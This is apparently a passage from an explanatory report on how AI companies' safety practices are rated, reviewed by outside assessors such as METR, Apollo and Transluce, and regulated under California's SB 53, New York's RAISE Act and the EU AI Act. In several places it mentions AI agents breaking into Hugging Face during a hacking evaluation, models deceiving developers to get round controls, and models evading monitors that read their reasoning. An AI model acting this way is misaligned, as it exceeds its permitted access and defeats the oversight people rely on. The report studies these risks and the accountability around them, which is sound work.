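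DeepSeek's and xAI's overall scores fell the most, and only Meta's rose. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by only 0.03 points, to just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, though one paragraph of the institute's report still gives it a C+. The two editions aren't fully comparable, because the institute added indicators for safety incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel.

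Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, although the company had weakened its pause commitment between the two editions. At least one reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the reviewers liked the framework's detail and its provisions for outside review, which evidently counted for more. The grade would mislead someone who cares mainly about the pause, though the written comments would not.

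#### The institute's own position

The institute's views affect what it measures. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another gives companies credit for answering the institute's survey. The panel includes the president of Encode, the advocacy group whose Nathan Calvin disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework, and David Krueger, whom the institute quotes as calling the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". These people know the subject well, and their strong views don't make their grades wrong, but a panel with different views might have graded the same evidence differently.

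Mistral objected to its grade, telling Axios that the index penalises developers who publish their models' weights, because their customers decide how to deploy the models and can build in whatever controls they need. The objection is fair for indicators that assume a company runs its own service. But customers can also remove controls, and a company that publishes weights can still publish a safety framework, as Mistral had promised to do at Seoul.

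The index isn't a fully independent check on SaferAI's scores. The institute used SaferAI's indicators for the frameworks domain, and SaferAI supplied much of the evidence behind them. If both organizations rate a framework highly, they may be relying on the same reading of it.

### Counting disclosures

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only disclosure. Developers can earn up to 100 points for publishing information on topics such as their training data, their computing power and how people use their models. Unflattering disclosures can also earn points. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition, which used some new indicators. IBM came first in 2025 with 95 points, even though METR had found that what IBM published was narrower than, or different from, the safety framework it was supposed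 to publish.

A similar count covers AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 64% of the safety information was missing for agents that browse the web, compared with 43% for chat agents.

### How weights decide rank

Combining a company's written framework and its conduct in one score requires deciding how much each counts. If company A scores 60 for its framework and 30 for its conduct, while company B scores 40 and 45, A ranks higher when the two count equally, but B ranks higher when conduct counts twice as much.

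| Weight of text to conduct | Company A | Company B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70:30 | 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 51 | 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 45 = 41.5 | A |
| 30:70 | 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 30 = 39 | 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 45 = 43.5 | B |

The two companies tie when text counts for about 43% of the score. Their ranking depends on how much weight the rater prefers to give text, even if neither company changes.

SaferAI's top two places are just as sensitive to the choice of weights. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because of its governance score. If governance counted for 15% of the total instead of 25%, and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would lead by 33.0% to 32.3%. Reasonable people could choose either set of weights, so the two companies are better described as level. G42's nine-point deficit is much harder to attribute to the weights.

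### Whether ratings reward paperwork

A company can raise its SaferAI score by writing more. Amazon got the top mark for protecting its models' weights, 74%, after writing nearly three pages of details such as its encryption standards. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite having promised to share its test results, but this didn't lower its score because SaferAI rated only the framework.

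Stelling and colleagues accept that a company could score well even if it set its thresholds too high or hired poor auditors. They defend looking only at frameworks because a framework is a lasting commitment, while a system card may describe something the company did only once. Looking only at frameworks also stops companies from gaining an advantage just by publishing a lot. This is a good defence of the study as a rating of texts, but it doesn't justify using the scores to say which company is safest.

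The Future of Life Institute's index is less open to this objection. For example, its reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

### Whether older industries' standards fit

One SaferAI criterion asks companies to state the risk they accept as a probability multiplied by a quantity of harm. All twelve companies scored zero. But a company that stated an exact probability might be making it up, because nobody has data on pandemics caused with the help of AI comparable to the millions of flights from which an airline can estimate its accident rate. Anthropic has said that the science of evaluating models isn't yet good enough to show definitively whether a model has passed some of its thresholds, and the probability of a catastrophe is even harder to establish.

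Stelling and colleagues say they deliberately set an aspirational standard and that low scores may be natural in a young field. They add that AI companies must not rely on learning from accidents the way older industries did. The 54% figure is their strongest reply, because it includes only practices that some company has already written down. This argument is strong for governance, since a developer can appoint a risk officer without any new science. It is weaker for risk analysis, and a company that admits it can't estimate a probability shouldn't score lower than one that invents a figure.

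Some criteria also reflect one side of an unsettled debate. A company loses marks for judging its safeguards against its competitors', although there is a respectable case for measuring the risk a company adds. Other criteria may suit some frameworks more than others. METR notes that Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use rather than only catastrophic ones, which may partly explain why they scored 16% and 8%.

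### Whether silence should count as failure

In SaferAI's study, as in the study of the White House commitments, a zero may mean only that the company published nothing. Stelling and colleagues answer that they chose practices companies should document publicly, and that a low score means the framework "likely describes inadequate risk management". That second point is right about the framework, but the company may do more in private than its framework describes.

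The Future of Life Institute tries to fill the gaps with its survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it and took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to credit. The institute admits that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Its reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence on whistleblowing at the lowest-ranked companies. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted no reports of retaliation.

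Chinese companies are particularly hard to rate because they often follow government standards instead of publishing their own promises. The institute gave its reviewers a helpful summary of the Chinese rules, but the reviewers still had to decide how much credit a company deserves for obeying them.

Raters should count it as a failure when a company promised to publish a framework and hasn't. But they should treat undisclosed details about how a company guards its model weights as unknown, and the institute sensibly leaves that subject out.

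### Using a rating

A rating is most useful as a guide to the evidence behind it. SaferAI published quotations and reasons for all 780 of its scores, so a reader who wants to know about pauses can look up that criterion and ignore the total. The institute's grading sheets can be used in a similar way, although they don't show how each expert weighed the evidence.

A rating's date also matters. The summer index has a cutoff of 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's C does not reflect the Hugging Face break-in or anything the company did with Astra. For SaferAI's scores, the version of the framework matters more than the publication date.

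Small differences between scores are best ignored unless they remain when the criteria are weighted differently. It also helps to know what the rater believes, who paid for or helped with the rated document, and whether a second rating used the same evidence.

None of these scores certifies that a product is safe. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends using the index to compare how suppliers govern themselves, not to rank their products. A hospital choosing between two models would still have to test both on the tasks it would use them for.

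## What access and law add to outside scrutiny

A system card contains what a company chose to publish, so careful reading won't reveal a test the company left out. Outsiders learn about omissions mainly from people with inside access or from disclosures required by law. Four groups have such access: testers who receive a model before release, reviewers who read an unredacted report, assessors who work inside the company for a while, and the company's own staff. They differ in what they can see, who pays them, and whether the company can stop them from looking or publishing.

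### Testing before release

OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4. These groups choose their own methods, and their tests of GPT-5 covered long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. Government institutes do this work with public money, while private testers often have a contract with the developer. Either way, the developer usually decides who gets access, to which version of the model and for how long. For example, Apollo had only three days with Astra, which limited what it could conclude.

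Outside evaluators would still miss a lot if they only got more time with a finished model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, which went into a system card dated 9 July 2026. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in that same month. Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a final version could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development. It also argued that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and controls, which evaluators who receive only the model can't inspect. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the break-in supports it.

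### Reviewing the unredacted report

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments using material the public can't see. For the first review, in October 2025, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

The reviews have been mixed. In March 2026, METR found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly in its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support the claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Even in a second version of that review, which took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make, METR doubted that people give well-calibrated answers to the kind of survey Anthropic had used. It also thought that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

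METR published two reviews of the August Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal copy of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

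These reviews came out on 20 October and 5 November, more than two months after Anthropic said it didn't need to pause, so they could inform its next decision but not that one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) accompanied the second review. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers still can't check the reasoning, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

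Readers therefore have to trust METR as well as Anthropic. That is an improvement, since METR doesn't sell the models. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it shouldn't need any one AI company's money. However, it disclosed in the same year that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but such incidents give companies a fair reason to limit what outsiders can take away.

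METR has also tried assessing several companies together. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Each company could decide which of its non-public information appeared, but none could veto the joint report. METR plans to repeat the assessment periodically, whether or not anyone is releasing a model, so that it can cover systems that companies use only internally.

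#### When Anthropic must have a review

Anthropic's policy requires less review than METR has been doing, because review is mandatory only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is heavily redacted. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that the redactions are too heavy, but the first condition depends on Anthropic concluding that its model has crossed the threshold for automated research. METR's doubts about the early-warning threshold show that a company and its reviewer can disagree about such questions.

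Since version 3.2, the Trust has been able to request a review when neither condition is met, and it must approve the reviewers. This power to request a review is probably the most valuable part of the arrangement, because managers can't avoid a review by deciding that a model isn't capable enough. But the Trust may ask for a private review, which the public might never hear about.

For a compulsory review, Anthropic promises to let reviewers publish anything, including complaints about its conduct, except confidential information. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under weaker terms, since Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but they expected the terms to be different for future work.

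Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It also named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic, but the two have a commercial partnership, which a harsh assessment could put at risk.

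Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section in which Claude reviews part of the risk assessment. This review may catch errors, but it can't replace outside review.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

An embedded assessor works inside a company and can follow a question from one document or person to the next. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends that developers start with assessments of how they monitor AI agents internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. It also recommends continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every three months.

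Sam Altman promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, notes that one principle would give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that a company skipped a test.

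OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
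| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, is planned |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks on site from early December; one public report |

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, staff at the nonprofit research lab will see several models with their raw reasoning, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They will also see safety case documents and transcripts from training runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

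Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and can screen them for conflicts of interest. OpenAI's rules for the whole programme also cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. It can also go to the committee directly. The committee will get the complete report, which is important because the committee can halt a release under the attorneys general's terms.

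The public will get less, because OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. If an unreleased model has a serious problem, the committee could be the only people outside OpenAI's management who learn of it. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal deployment, which is the stage outsiders most need help to see.

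#### What employees tell an assessor

Apollo's agreement, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also bars it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

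Suppose an engineer at Halden tells an assessor that the company's filters were off for two weeks in May. Under terms like these, the assessor would look for logs that prove it. If there were none and Halden refused to confirm the claim, the assessor could publish only that Halden had declined to confirm something and that the conclusions were weaker as a result. The rule protects a company from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company block publication of anything that only its staff can prove.

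OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential evidence, but it may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

#### Whether Altman kept his promise

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report something discreetly would probably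 not approach them.

OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors could ask to speak to other employees. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that researchers at Nightingale said the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

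Altman has not yet kept his promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz agrees, but he welcomes the pilot and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. He also accepts that the programme plausibly meets the weaker promise in September's Joint Commitment, which requires only an independent auditor or evaluator. OpenAI could still keep Altman's promise by widening the access, and it intends to have Transluce carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

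The four assessors also differ in how independent they are. Goodfire's work is the least like an audit, though it may be very useful to OpenAI. Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's researchers improve safety, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

### Staff who report breaches

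Employees see more than any assessor, and they are there when something goes wrong. But they depend on the company for their salary, shares and often a reference for their next job.

Anthropic's policy lets staff report a possible breach, anonymously or by name, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive. Anthropic promises to investigate each report, protect the person who made it and update the board every quarter. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised procedure that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help those who are too unsure to accuse anyone.

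Anthropic says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. But it decides whether to tell the public about a confirmed breach, even one involving a material safety risk. It also promises to commission a third-party review roughly once a year, which will check whether it followed the policy's main procedures but not whether its decisions were good.

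### How California turns a framework into a duty

All these arrangements depend on a company's consent, which it can withdraw. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes some disclosure compulsory. It covers developers that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

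These large developers must publish and follow safety frameworks that describe how they set thresholds, judge safeguards, use outside assessors, protect unreleased model weights and manage risks from internal use. They must publish any material change to a framework, with their reasons, within 30 days. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

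Other provisions apply to smaller frontier developers too:

- **Incidents:** A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- **False statements:** A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.
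- **Staff:** A developer may not punish employees responsible for critical safety risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates.

Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to need a framework. The threat of an investigation and of documents coming out in court probably matters more.

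The incident rule may not cover some events that people would expect it to cover. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. In the Hugging Face break-in, nobody was hurt and the agents were running a hacking evaluation. OpenAI would have had to decide whether the agents had used deception and whether the evaluation was designed to elicit it, so it isn't clear that the law required a report.

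#### What California still has to decide

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment with a group led by Scott Singer, explains the thinking behind the law. Companies know most about their own models, so the state trusts them to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence. Government bodies are then supposed to check the companies' claims. The law is meant to produce evidence for later rules, not to settle what counts as safe.

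So far, California's approach relies more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, and Ziosi and colleagues say that California needs to strengthen the organisations that could evaluate those claims. The state also has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and decide how to sort the reports. It is also unsettled how detailed a framework must be. If a vague one is enough, the duty to follow it may mean little.

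Few people have expertise in this area, and they move between employers. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives incident reports. California will have trouble finding reviewers with no ties to the companies, though these moves don't discredit the report.

### How the European and New York rules differ

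| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

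New York's law closely follows California's but sets a shorter deadline for incident reports and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Legislators first passed a version that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban. Illinois has a similar framework, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

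The European code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are binding. Signing the code gives a company an accepted way to show that it meets those duties, and a company that doesn't sign has to prove compliance some other way. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. That threshold is a tenth of California's, so the Act covers more models.

The code is also more demanding. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and usually to have independent outside evaluators assess it. They send their frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, but the public may see only summaries. The penalties can also be much larger. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

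### OpenAI's legal text and its voluntary one

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both its framework under California's law and the public summary of a fuller one for the EU. It is more specific than the voluntary Preparedness Framework. OpenAI names the legal entities responsible in California and in Europe, which its Charter did not do. It commits to assess the framework at least once a year and to publish material changes within 30 days. When it accepts a risk, it must record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting that risk would no longer hold.

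The legal text also covers more dangers. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, but harmful manipulation returned under the European code. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets out no tiers for it, though it describes three for loss of control. At the second tier, a model can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning.

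However, the document that California requires OpenAI to follow is weaker than the Preparedness Framework on the strongest promise, which is to halt development and was at the centre of the Astra episode. Its top tier for hacking uses almost the same words as the Framework's Critical threshold, but it has no direct counterpart to that promise. OpenAI instead says that it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable until extra measures sufficiently reduce that risk.

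The European rules led to a new duty for OpenAI in California. SB 53 does not ban deploying a dangerous model, but it requires OpenAI to follow its published framework. That framework now prohibits deployment at unacceptable risk, though OpenAI still decides what risk is acceptable.

### Whether legal force makes promises vaguer

A law like California's gives companies a reason to promise less. If Halden's legal framework said that outsiders would attack its filters for four weeks, stopping after three would be a violation. Halden could stop whenever it liked if the framework said only that it "may" use outside testers. OpenAI's legal text similarly says that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts".

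But the law can't explain most of the vagueness in safety frameworks. OpenAI published its promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk in April 2025, five months before California passed SB 53. The legal text is also firmer than the voluntary one in places, mostly where the European code requires specific content. EU officials receive a fuller version, so some of what looks vague to the public may be clearer to them.

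The better-supported worry is that companies will divide their promises between a document written to meet legal requirements and a voluntary one. OpenAI already does this, and Anthropic says it will use separate documents where regulations exceed or differ from its policy. Keeping the ambitious promises voluntary lets a company experiment and admit mistakes without inviting a lawsuit, but a state often can't directly enforce the promises people quote most.

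The law can still apply to the voluntary document, because a company's false claim to have followed it could count as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The good-faith exemption would help a company that could point to unclear wording, as OpenAI did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. California could reduce the incentive to be vague by requiring a minimum level of detail, including numbers.

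### Testing and inquiries by federal officials

Federal officials can also get evidence through voluntary testing and export controls. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary arrangement under which companies would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order says that it creates no licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. A company can hardly refuse a voluntary test when the government can make it withdraw its models. According to The Information, the administration was still declining to release information about the arrangement in early November, so the public has learned little from it.

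The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to provide documents and testimony. In October, CBS News reported that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios later reported that it was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency's power over deceptive practices could cover voluntary promises, because a company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't use may be misleading its customers. FTC investigations are usually confidential, so the public may see the evidence only if the agency brings a case or announces a settlement.
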